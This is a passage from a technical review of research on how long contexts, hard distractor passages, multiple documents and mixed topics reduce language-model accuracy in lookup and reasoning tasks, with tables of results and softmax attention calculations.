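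Even so, distance alone can't explain the effect of masking, because Liu's neutral and masked contexts put the evidence equally far from the question. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 96 to 99% right when it could attend to the filler and 48 to 54% when it could not. With random numbers as the filler, masking lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the filler visible did not lower it at all. Only the masked context has an empty gap, which ordinary training text never contains. The tokens in between may also help pass information along, but neither study tested this.

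I would not count the masking experiments as evidence about ordinary long inputs, at least for lookup.

The dispute is still open for reasoning. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with two other models and also found losses, this time of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5% with visible neutral text and 53.9% with the same text masked, so masking again did more harm. But Liu did not test visible text on MMLU beyond that length, so some of the loss at 30,000 tokens could come from length. Du and colleagues linked their results to the positions models are trained on, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

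### Lookup

The softmax formula shows why neutral text can do so little harm. If one token of evidence scores 10 and 32,000 filler tokens all score 0, the evidence gets about 41% of the attention. If the filler doubles, the evidence needs a score only 0.7 higher to keep the same share. By contrast, a single other token that also scores 10 takes as much attention as the evidence.

But if the evidence scores only 4, its share among those 32,000 tokens is about 0.2%. Length should therefore matter much more when the evidence is a weak match for the question. Consistent with this, recent models score almost perfectly on the plain needle test at a million tokens, while GPT-4o's score on NoLiMa drops at only 32,000. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in age and some passages in NoLiMa's books may have resembled the needle.

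Position can also limit lookup near the end of a model's range. An and colleagues renumbered distant tokens in two large open models to reuse distances common in training. This raised the models' scores on long-context tests by more than 10 points without further training or changes to the text. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that rotary embeddings become unreliable as a context grows, whatever it contains. A token that outscores another at one position may score lower than it at a different position, and the chance of this approaches one half as the context grows. The near-perfect needle scores at a million tokens suggest that current models have not reached that point on easy lookups, or that they avoid it in some way.

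For lookup, then, length alone does little harm as long as the evidence matches the question well and the context is within the range the model has learned to handle. Tests with real documents support this. In *MUDDLE* (2026), adding random documents barely changed gpt-5-mini's accuracy. Documents of the same length on the source's topic lowered it more, although the effect was small and varied by model.

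### Reasoning

Reasoning is different, because visible and plainly irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when the model has the whole problem directly in front of it. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before olympiad maths problems. The prompt marked the plays as old data and showed where they ended. All five models did worse:

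| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Change in reasoning length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | −21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | −51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | −32% |

The plays did not seem to confuse the models. When Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, they found only brief remarks that the text was irrelevant. That model took almost as long to reach its first candidate answer as it did without filler, but then did much less checking. In one test, they cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without filler and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it.

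Less checking explains only part of the loss. Rodionov and colleagues told the models to check their work again, once with the plays in the context and once without. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays and to 71.8% without them, close to its original score. They also trained a smaller model to reason at its usual length despite irrelevant text, but its accuracy still fell when they added the text.

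Having other material in the context seems to matter, as well as how much of it there is, because the harm doesn't simply grow with the number of tokens. Adding only a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on an easier set of problems. Four of the five models did worse on the olympiad problems when the prompt contained a second problem to solve than when it contained 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The fifth, gpt-oss-120b, scored the same in both cases.

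Length affects easy problems much less. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put 64,000 tokens of news and Wikipedia text before school maths problems. Four of five models scored no more than 2 points lower than without the text, and the fifth scored 10 points lower, which is only five problems out of 50. Moving the problem to the middle of the text made little difference to three of the models, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by about 30 points. In an 8,000-token context, the same move lowered that model's score by only 4 points, so its loss depended on the combination of length and position.

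The type of filler affects some models more than others. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) added Korean prose, English translations, symbols or lists to questions with up to 100 options. The added length did not generally hurt performance, but HyperCLOVA X Think did much worse when the filler was English text.

There is little evidence on newer models at much greater lengths. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks of linked items, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% as the context grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the test was too small to show whether the 11-point drop, which would matter to users, was real.

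Length can therefore lower accuracy on hard reasoning even when the context contains no confusing passages, by anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points on the olympiad problems. Removing text helps in such cases. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the evidence, then answer from the copy alone in a new, much shorter prompt. When the original context included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Because the new prompt removed both the essays' content and their length, the result doesn't show which had lowered accuracy. In some filtering experiments, though, shortening the context helped regardless of what the experimenters removed.

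## How similar passages compete with the right one

A second code for the same river is an extreme distractor, since most hard distractors in a real folder only resemble the gold passage. An experimenter can measure the harm they do by keeping the number and length of the passages fixed and changing only how closely the distractors match the question.

### Swapping hard distractors for weaker ones

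Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tested two small open models on two versions of a context that were nearly the same length but differed in how many excerpts closely matched the question. Each context contained 20 excerpts of about 50 words, one of which had the answer to a question about a Wikipedia article. In the first version, the other 19 were the excerpts that a keyword search had ranked highest for the question. The second version replaced 15 of those 19 with excerpts from far down the ranking. They removed any other excerpt that contained the answer's wording.

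They scored the answers in three ways. Exact match requires the same words as the reference answer, F1 gives partial credit for shared words, and answer inclusion only requires the right answer to appear somewhere in the output. These are the results for the first two:

| Context | Phi-2, exact match (%) | Phi-2, F1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
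| Gold passage alone | 52.5 | 0.704 | 51.5 | 0.683 |
| With 19 hard distractors | 24.5 | 0.459 | 22.0 | 0.387 |
| With 4 hard and 15 low-ranked distractors | 30.5 | 0.516 | 26.5 | 0.455 |

Length barely changed between the last two rows, so the small improvement must come from weaker competition. Phi-2 regained 6 of the 28 points it had lost on exact match, and Qwen regained 4.5 of 29.5, which could be due to chance. The four hard distractors still in the context may explain much of the remaining loss. Repantis and colleagues didn't test a context without hard distractors, so the number of excerpts could matter too.

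Exact match also understates the models' accuracy. With 19 hard distractors, Phi-2's output included the right answer 70% of the time, but usually with other words around it, which exact match counts as wrong.

The effect nearly vanished with 80-word excerpts. Qwen scored 31.0% with the gold passage alone and 29.5% with 19 hard distractors, so there was little to regain. Swapping 15 of the distractors did not improve exact match and raised F1 by 0.02. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts keep more of the text that shows which passage answers the question. Likewise, the clause with the Orrin Glass date would be easier to confuse with another supplier's if the excerpt left out the supplier's name.

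A separate test used 80-word excerpts and added up to 79 hard distractors. Qwen's exact-match score fell gradually from 31.0% to 24.0%, and its F1 from 0.575 to 0.411. This test didn't filter out excerpts that contained the answer's wording, and adding distractors also made the context longer.

### Larger models

Stronger models can also confuse passages that share only a format. In one experiment, *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* gave models 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and asked for one fact about a fictional character, such as the name of a castle. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were about unrelated objects or other aspects of the same fictional world. When every record used the same wording to name a different character's castle, Claude got 4 of 36 questions wrong and GPT-4.1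 got 2 of 60 wrong. No record gave the same character a second castle, so this is some evidence that a shared format can cause errors even without rival values. Liu could not test this in contexts this long. The numbers are small, though, and the results exclude more than a third of the calls to Claude because they failed.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *Lost in the Noise*. They added either a random document or a hard distractor to questions from eleven existing tests. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with no distractor, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with a hard distractor. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 85.0%, 74.0% and 64.3%. Hard distractors did not always do more harm than random documents. On another test, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.0% to 41.0% with random documents but only to 63.3% with hard distractors.

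A language model wrote these hard distractors specifically for each question. They may be more misleading than anything a search would find in a real folder, so passages from a real folder might cause a smaller drop than the 50 points Gemini lost here.

### The first tenth does most of the damage

Gao and colleagues varied the proportion of hard distractors while holding context length fixed, at values from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Questions in three of their four sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA) mostly need one fact, while those in HotpotQA need facts from more than one place. Each combination of model, length and proportion had 200 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little.

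The table gives accuracy at 128,000 tokens, averaged over the four sets, with neutral filler making up the rest of the context. The last column is the share of the total drop in accuracy that had occurred when 10% of the distractors were hard. If every hard distractor lowered accuracy equally, this share would be 10%.

| Model | No hard distractors (%) | 1% hard | 10% hard | All hard | Loss in the first 10% |
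| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.1 | 39.9 | 33.4 | 24.4 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 82.6 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 27.8 | 70% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.8 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 78.4 | 44% |

The early drop was steep on every set of questions, but steeper on some than others. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the first 10% accounted for half of the loss on Natural Questions but only 22% on PopQA. (The paper's text gives 58% for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, but its accuracy tables give 63% for it and 58% for Llama-3.1-8B.) The curve was similar when random distractors replaced the filler. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.4% with none of the distractors hard, 67.9% with 10% hard and 65.6% with all of them hard.

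Gao and colleagues compare this to the first drop of ink in a glass of water, which makes the number of distractors sound smaller than it is. A context of 128,000 tokens holds roughly a thousand of their passages, so the first 1% is about ten hard distractors and the first 10% is about a hundred. A folder with a dozen near-matches to the Orrin Glass clause would be close to the 1% column, where the two strongest models lost about 4 points and the weakest lost 19.

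### Why the curve bends

The softmax formula predicts a curve like this. Suppose the gold passage has Tg tokens, each with the score s, and the distractors have Td tokens in total. A proportion p of them belongs to hard distractors, whose tokens score Dh lower than s. The others belong to filler and score De lower. Leaving out the question and instructions, the gold passage's share of the attention is

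`share = Tg·exp(s) / (Tg·exp(s) + (1 − p)·Td·exp(s − De) + p·Td·exp(s − Dh))`

Dividing the top and bottom by Tg·exp(s) gives

`share = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb)`

where

`a = (Td/Tg)·exp(−De)` and `b = (Td/Tg)·exp(−Dh)`

Here a is the total pull of the distractors if all of them are filler, and b is their total pull if all of them are hard, both relative to the gold passage. Each hard distractor that replaces filler adds the same amount to the denominator. Raising the denominator from 1 to 2 halves the share, while raising it from 100 to 101 hardly changes it, so the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. It is convex because its second derivative is positive whenever b differs from a. Gao and colleagues' own version leaves out Tg, as if the gold passage were a single token. That makes the predicted share too low, but the curve is still convex.

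Scores measured in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B were about 7 to 10 lower for filler than for the gold passage, but only 2 to 3 lower for hard distractors. The gap between filler and hard distractors averaged 5.83, so a hard token gets about e^5.83, or 340, times as much attention as a filler token. The gap was widest, at 8.0, when only 1% of the distractors were hard, and narrowed to 4.1 when 90% were, so the first hard distractors added matter even more.

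As an illustration, take Td/Tg = 1,000, De = 8 and Dh = 2.17:

| Proportion of hard distractors | Gold passage's attention share |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 75% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 10% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0.9% |

About nine tenths of the fall comes in the first 10%. Accuracy fell less abruptly in all four models, which is not surprising, because answers don't get worse in proportion to the share. The small Qwen model that Liu tested lost almost no accuracy until its share had dropped to about half the normal level.

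The curve should be straighter in short contexts. At Td/Tg = 31, or about 4,000 tokens, the formula predicts only a third of the fall in the first 10%. This fits Llama-3.1-8B's results at that length well, where 29% of the total accuracy loss occurs in the first 10%.

Hard distractors don't all get the same score, and because softmax exaggerates differences, the strongest few take most of the attention. Ghaffari and colleagues calculated that if scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of N scores is likely to be roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. That is 2.4 for 20 distractors, 3.0 for 100 and 3.7 for 1,000, so the highest score keeps rising as the context grows, but more and more slowly. In Llama-3-8B, the highest score (measured from the attention each sentence received) came within 7% of this prediction for 20 to 100 sentences, although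 the scores were not quite normal.

### Sharpening the attention

If hard distractors score too close to the gold passage, one possible fix is to widen the gaps by lowering the softmax temperature. Softmax divides every score by the temperature before taking the exponential, so a temperature below 1 gives more of the attention to the highest scores.

Gao and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They argue that the model learned to work with a temperature of 1, so changing it afterwards disrupts its other computations. The possible gain was also small. In the illustration above, with 10% hard distractors, a temperature of 0.9 would raise the gold passage's share from 7.9% to 9.9%.

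Training the model to handle distractors works better than changing the prompt. Lee and colleagues rewarded models during training both for the correct answer and for copying or paraphrasing the useful part of the context. This raised Qwen3-4B's average score with hard distractors from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only the answer raised it to 31.5, and changing only the prompt raised it to 25.0.

### How distractors change a model's internal state

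Attention shows which passages a model draws on, but not how it uses them. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) studied hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at every layer. They varied the documents in the context and compared the resulting hidden states of the last token before the answer, using Gemma 3 27B, a Llama 4 model and Qwen3-Next-80B.

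In an early layer (12) of the Llama model, the hidden states looked much the same for all documents. By layer 23, the states for random documents had formed a separate group. The states for relevant documents and hard distractors stayed mixed together until around layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. The model seems to separate out off-topic documents fairly early, but it needs most of its layers to distinguish a relevant document from one that is merely on the same topic, and it doesn't always succeed.

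The answers differed in the same way. When the only document was random, Gemma declined to answer about 98% of TriviaQA questions and answered at most 2% incorrectly. When the document was a hard distractor, Gemma answered 25% to 30% incorrectly. If someone asks about Orrin Glass when the contract is missing from the folder, the negotiation email is therefore more likely than the furnace manual to lead to a wrong answer.

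Yeh and Li also combined one relevant document with three others. The hidden state stayed close to what it was with the relevant document alone. They interpret this as the relevant document anchoring the model, and conclude that models can tolerate extra documents and that some systems need less filtering. But on questions the models could not answer from memory, adding three hard distractors lowered accuracy on every test, by between 8 and 24 points and by about 14 on average. Three random documents lowered it by only 2 or 3 points on average, and sometimes raised it. Hidden states that look close in a two-dimensional plot can evidently still lead to different answers.

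Hard distractors also affect how models reason. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote longer reasoning but got fewer answers right when the distractor was more similar to the question. In Rodionov and colleagues' experiments with Shakespeare, by contrast, irrelevant text made the reasoning shorter. A plausible explanation is that models spend extra effort only on passages that might be useful.

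The models also became less certain of each word they wrote as the number of hard distractors rose to ten. In a separate test, which added a misleading sentence to simple arithmetic problems, a small Qwen model attended more to that sentence when it got the answer wrong. This fits the idea that hard distractors do harm by drawing attention, although confusion about the problem could also make a model attend more to the sentence.

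### Removing passages

Gao and colleagues tested whether filtering out hard distractors helps, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one context, which started at 131,000 tokens with 80% hard and 20% random distractors, they removed only hard ones, about 20,000 tokens at a time. In the other, which started with the opposite mix, they removed only random ones.

| Context length (tokens) | Hard, after removing hard distractors | Hard, after removing random distractors |
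| --- | --- | --- |
| 131,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 97% |

Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both contexts as they shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens. The first context did better only in the last step, when it had almost no hard distractors left.

The curve predicts part of this. It is flat from 80% to 44% hard, so a filter that removes most hard distractors but leaves a substantial number gains little from targeting them. But the formula can't explain why removing random distractors helped just as much. That left all the hard ones, about 26,000 tokens, so if random passages compete as weakly as filler, the gold passage's share should have stayed at around 4%.

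Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from the shorter context. Their main experiment can be used to check this, because some of its contexts had the same amount of hard distractors but different amounts of filler. In each column below, the context has about 25,600 tokens of hard distractors, and nearly all the rest is neutral filler. The figures are again averages over the four sets of questions.

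| Model | 32,000 tokens (%) | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25 | 36 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 76 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 54 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 84 | 86 | 83 |

Doubling the context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens did little harm to any model's accuracy. Doubling it again, to 128,000, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 7 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by about 17, but Qwen3-Next-80B's by only about 3. Gao and colleagues used the first two models for their filtering experiments, and both are designed to accept at most about 128,000 tokens. Much of the benefit of removing random passages may therefore have come from shortening the input so that it was no longer near that limit.

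Random passages also compete a little with the right one. When they replaced the filler, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell 9 points instead of 6 as the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell 24 instead of 19.

Added length can therefore reduce accuracy even without competing passages, including on questions that mostly ask for one fact. Liu found that neutral text did no harm to a small model at 32,000 tokens, and these results are consistent with that up to about 64,000. Beyond that, some models lose accuracy when only repeated filler is added, and they lose more when the context also contains hard distractors. Without hard distractors, increasing the filler from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and about 10 for Qwen2.5-7B, but did not lower it for Qwen3-Next-80B.

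In another experiment, Gao and colleagues shortened the context while keeping the proportion of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose along nearly the same curve in all three cases, and they attribute this gain to length alone. But shortening the context also removed about four fifths of the hard distractors, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

### Filtering with newer models

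Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, removed text from several long-context tests while keeping everything needed for the answer. In one of them, BABILong, the context consists of simple statements about people moving around and carrying objects, scattered through text from old books. These were the scores with the full context and with a quarter of it:

| Model | Full context (%) | A quarter, evidence kept (%) |
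| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 |

Removing the books helped the two weaker models and made no clear difference to the other two. Arjmandi attributes the lack of difference to a ceiling effect, but Opus still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Its remaining errors probably came from combining the statements, since it was nearly perfect on questions that needed only one. The contexts had at most about 32,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text, so the results are weak evidence about how models handle hard distractors or contexts near their maximum length.

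On MRCR, the test with many similar requests in one conversation, Haiku's score rose by 20 points after the same treatment, while Sonnet's fell by 11 and Opus's by 6. With only 50 conversations, Sonnet's drop was the only statistically significant change. Arjmandi had removed the other turns but kept the strongest competitors, which are all the replies that closely resemble the correct one, because the model has to count through them to find the right one.

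Filtering can also delete information the model needs, and none of these gains would offset that loss. When Arjmandi cut BABILong contexts to a quarter of their length by deleting the middle, without checking what was in it, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92.1% to 30.8%. Fewer than 1% of the shortened contexts still contained all of the task's statements.

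## What happens as sources multiply and topics mix

Even if a folder's total length stays the same, the Orrin Glass clause could be harder to find when the folder holds more documents or covers more subjects. Twenty short contracts might be harder for a model to search than four long ones with the same total number of tokens. A folder that mixes contracts with lab reports and emails about parking might be harder to search than one with only contracts, or it might be easier, because fewer of its documents resemble the right one.

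### More documents in the same space

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the context length fixed. It used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, each of which comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs from different articles. Each question needs facts from two to four of these paragraphs, and the rest are on related topics. The researchers cut the set to 15, 10 and 8 paragraphs, and finally to only the needed ones. Each time, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with surrounding text from the original articles, which kept the total length the same and the needed facts in similar positions.

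Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored 5 to 10% higher with fewer documents. The pattern was weaker in the smaller versions of each model. Qwen2's scores were similar regardless of the number of documents, though slightly higher at 8 and 10.

Levy and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long context. Their design can't quite show this, because it changed the kind of text as well as the number of documents. They replaced hard distractors with text from just before or after the remaining paragraphs, which had not been selected for its resemblance to the question. When only the needed paragraphs remained, all of the added text was about the same subjects as the evidence, and it may have clarified what each paragraph was about or even repeated some of the facts.

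Another of their experiments suggests that the number of documents was not the main problem. When they used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the larger models did better as the number of documents rose. If more sources were harmful in themselves, random ones should have lowered the scores too.

Competition between passages could explain both results. Suppose that paragraphs chosen for the question compete most with the evidence, random paragraphs compete least, and text from the same articles as the evidence falls in between. Added documents replace text from those articles, so they would make the context harder when they closely match the question and easier when they are random. This is an interpretation, because Levy and colleagues did not measure how closely the added text matched the questions.

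### When every item counts

When a model has to use every item it is given, it does worse as the number of items grows. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 short items and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when shown the item alone. Success rates dropped noticeably above 200 items, and at 2,000 they were below 20% for every model.

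To test length separately, they added the filler sentences about green grass and blue sky that Gao and colleagues used. This raised the average length per item from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates stayed about the same. Among inputs with the same number of items, length had no clear relation to success.

A single misjudged item can also make a total wrong. If a model judged each item correctly 99.9% of the time, it would get all of 200 items right in 82% of attempts, but all of 2,000 in only 14%. The models also made mistakes in adding up their own correct judgements. These results apply to questions such as how many contracts in the folder end in 2027. They are weak evidence of how well a model finds the date in one contract, where it can ignore everything else.

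### Retrieving more passages

Developers of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved text, met the problem of too many sources early on, when they had to decide how many passages to give the model. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested this with four models on questions from Natural Questions. With e5, a strong retriever, accuracy first rose as they added passages, then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, a weaker retriever that matches keywords, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

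Accuracy can rise and then fall because each extra passage does two things. It may be the gold passage, which helps, but it also competes with the gold passage if that is already there. Roughly, the system's accuracy is the chance that the retriever has found the gold passage multiplied by the reader's accuracy when it has. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the top 40 passages included the evidence about 90% of the time with e5 and 73% with BM25. The other numbers in this example are invented:

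| Retriever | Passages | Gold passage found | Reader's accuracy if found | System's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 5 | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 40 | 90% | 64% | 58% |
| Weak | 5 | 45% | 80% | 36% |
| Weak | 40 | 73% | 64% | 47% |

A longer list hurts the reader equally in both cases, but it can help the weak retriever more. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) offers a similar explanation for its results. Accuracy peaked at one or two documents with its best retriever and at about three with a weaker one, and was still rising at five with BM25.

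The real difference may be larger than in the example, because a strong retriever can also find more confusing distractors. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving models one gold passage and a varying number of distractors from different retrievers. Distractors from e5 did more harm than random ones or those from BM25. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with hard distractors.

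Better retrieval doesn't always make the context harder to use, though. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models the Wikipedia articles they needed and filled the rest of the context, up to 128,000 tokens, with the articles that a retriever ranked highest. In 11 of 12 cases, a retriever that matches by meaning produced harder contexts than BM25 at the larger sizes. But combining the two retrievers improved the search without consistently making the distractors harder. Re-ranking the results by the links between articles improved both the search and the models' answers, in one case by 44%. Some of that gain may come from position, since the models received the articles in ranked order and a better ranking moves the needed ones nearer the top.

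### Thirty documents of the same kind

In ordinary retrieval tests, adding passages often adds new topics. *IMPLIRET* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses sets of artificial chats and forum posts that all have the same style and topic. A set might consist of 30 conversations in which the same person mentions what they did on various days. The questions are simple, but the documents state the answers indirectly. To find out what someone did on 6 October, for example, the model may have to notice a message from 13 October that says "seven days ago". Other questions involve prices or the locations of landmarks.

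The right document was always in the context, either alone or with 9 or 29 others. The scores are the percentage of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's output:

| Model | Right document alone | Among 10 | Among 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.9 | 23.2 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.1 | 33.9 | 23.4 |
| o4-mini | 92.7 | 79.6 | 55.5 |

(These are averages of the scores for the three types of question. The averages that the paper prints for GPT-4.1 differ by up to two points.)

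Thirty of these documents total about 4,000 to 17,000 tokens, which is short for any of these models. The documents don't vary in topic, yet two of the three models lost most of their accuracy with only nine other documents present. Length and the number of documents rose together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The task also resembles counting, because a model may have to work out a date or price in every document before it can identify the right one. That could explain why o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, did much better. Even so, its score on questions about dates fell from 74 with 10 documents to 15 with 30.

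Adding similar documents can also make the question itself ambiguous. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* used questions that people had written about individual research papers, but placed each paper among ten others. "What evaluation metrics were used?" is clear when asked about one paper but has no single answer across 11, so the experimenters had to add a cue to show which paper they meant. Likewise, "When does the contract end?" is clear when only one contract is open, but a question about a whole folder of contracts has to name the supplier. If it doesn't, and the model picks the wrong contract, the cause is the ambiguous question rather than a retrieval failure.

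### Context Rot

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from Chroma, covers a broader set of tests and gave a popular name to the decline in accuracy as inputs grow. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Most of the tests hid a one-sentence needle in Paul Graham's essays or in research papers, at eight context lengths and eleven positions. Chroma sells search software, so it benefits if customers send a model selected passages instead of everything they have, but it published its code, which lets others check the results.

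The first test varied how closely the needle matched the question. For each collection, Hong and colleagues wrote eight needles that answered the same question in different words. They measured the match by converting each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating how closely the needle's and question's embeddings pointed in the same direction. In short contexts, the better models did well even with poorly matched needles. As the context grew, accuracy fell faster for the poor matches than for the good ones. This agrees with NoLiMa's results, although most of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge and these did not. The needle's position made no notable difference.

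Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to length, since the needle and question stayed the same. However, they wrote the needles to fit a common theme in each collection. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and Graham's essays contain a lot of writing advice. They checked that nothing else in the essays answered the question, but a longer selection of essays would still contain more passages that resembled the answer. Their curves therefore probably reflect both length and competition from these passages.

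The second test added distractors. In the needle, the best tip from a college classmate was to write every week. The four distractors were a tip from a college professor, a tip from a high school classmate, the college classmate's worst tip, and a tip that the writer no longer considered the best. One distractor lowered accuracy, and all four together lowered it further. Distractors lowered accuracy more in longer contexts, and some lowered it much more than others. When unsure, Claude models tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one.

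These distractors are much like the near-matches in the Orrin Glass folder. The tip the writer later rejected is like a superseded draft, because nearly every word fits the question and only a short phrase shows that it is out of date.

### A needle that stands out

Two other tests in *Context Rot* bear more directly on mixed topics. In one, Hong and colleagues put needles about writing and needles about search technology into both Graham's essays and the research papers. In the essays, models did clearly better with the search technology needles, which clashed with the surrounding text. In the research papers, they did about equally well with both sets. If a change of topic made a fact harder to find, models should have done worse with the clashing needles.

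The second result may not be evidence against the idea that a needle is easier to find when it stands out, because the needles about search technology also matched their question more closely. Their similarity scores were 0.52 to 0.83, compared with 0.45 to 0.78 for the needles about writing. The closer match should have made them easier to find in either collection. In the essays they also stood out from the text, but in the papers they blended in, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the closer match. With only two collections, this is a guess, and Hong and colleagues did not draw a general conclusion.

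The other test compared normal text with the same text with its sentences in random order. All 18 models did better with the shuffled version. Hong and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a needle should stand out more in a coherent essay than in a jumble of sentences, and they don't know the reason. Abrupt jumps between sentences evidently did not stop the models from finding the needle. The result doesn't justify shuffling real documents, because the needle is a complete sentence that makes sense anywhere, while a clause such as "this agreement ends on 30 June 2027" is useless without the lines that name the parties.

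Hong and colleagues also used 306 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for past conversations. Models did much better with about 300 tokens of relevant excerpts than with full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly said that the full history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting. The full histories were longer, covered more topics and sometimes contained near-matches, so the comparison shows how large the combined loss can be but not how much each difference contributed.

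### Conversations that change subject

Long conversations often mix topics because people change the subject without starting a new chat. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined separate conversations and asked ten models at each turn whether the user had changed the subject and which earlier turns were still relevant. When the subject had changed, the correct answer to the second question was "none".

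In conversations made up of factual questions and answers, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly listed earlier turns as relevant at 88% of subject changes and GPT-4o-mini at 45%, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each did so at less than 1%. All ten models made this mistake more often in casual chats between people with invented personalities, including Claude (11%), o3 (31%) and GPT-4o-mini (100%). Casual chats probably resemble each other more than sets of factual questions do, so again the models had more trouble when the mixed material was similar. Sinha and colleagues did not test whether these mistakes led to wrong answers.

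Unrelated conversation can also interfere by containing other requests. Lee and colleagues added random chat history to their reasoning tests and found that it did the most harm when it came after the question. The models then tended to respond to the last message in the history instead of the question.

### A thread on many subjects

*Reconstructing the Right Episode* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE-QA, the closest test to a mixed context. It has 3,000 multiple-choice questions in ten areas, including law, finance, software and daily life. Each answer depends on an earlier part of a long conversation, with no markers between subjects. In one example, the user asks which language model to choose for a project, and the right answer depends on a much earlier rule that new projects must not need much computing power. The wrong options would usually be sensible.

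With only the relevant part of the conversation, two models that Feng and colleagues checked got every question right. Given the whole conversation, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.5% at 16,000 tokens and 29.8% at 128,000, when random guessing would give 25%. Stronger models did far better in a smaller test with 400 of the questions. Feng and colleagues also built a retriever that divides the conversation into episodes and gives the model only the few that best fit the question, about 1,000 tokens in all:

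| Model | Conversation length (tokens) | Whole conversation (%) | Selected episodes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 128,000 | 29.8 | 73.8 |
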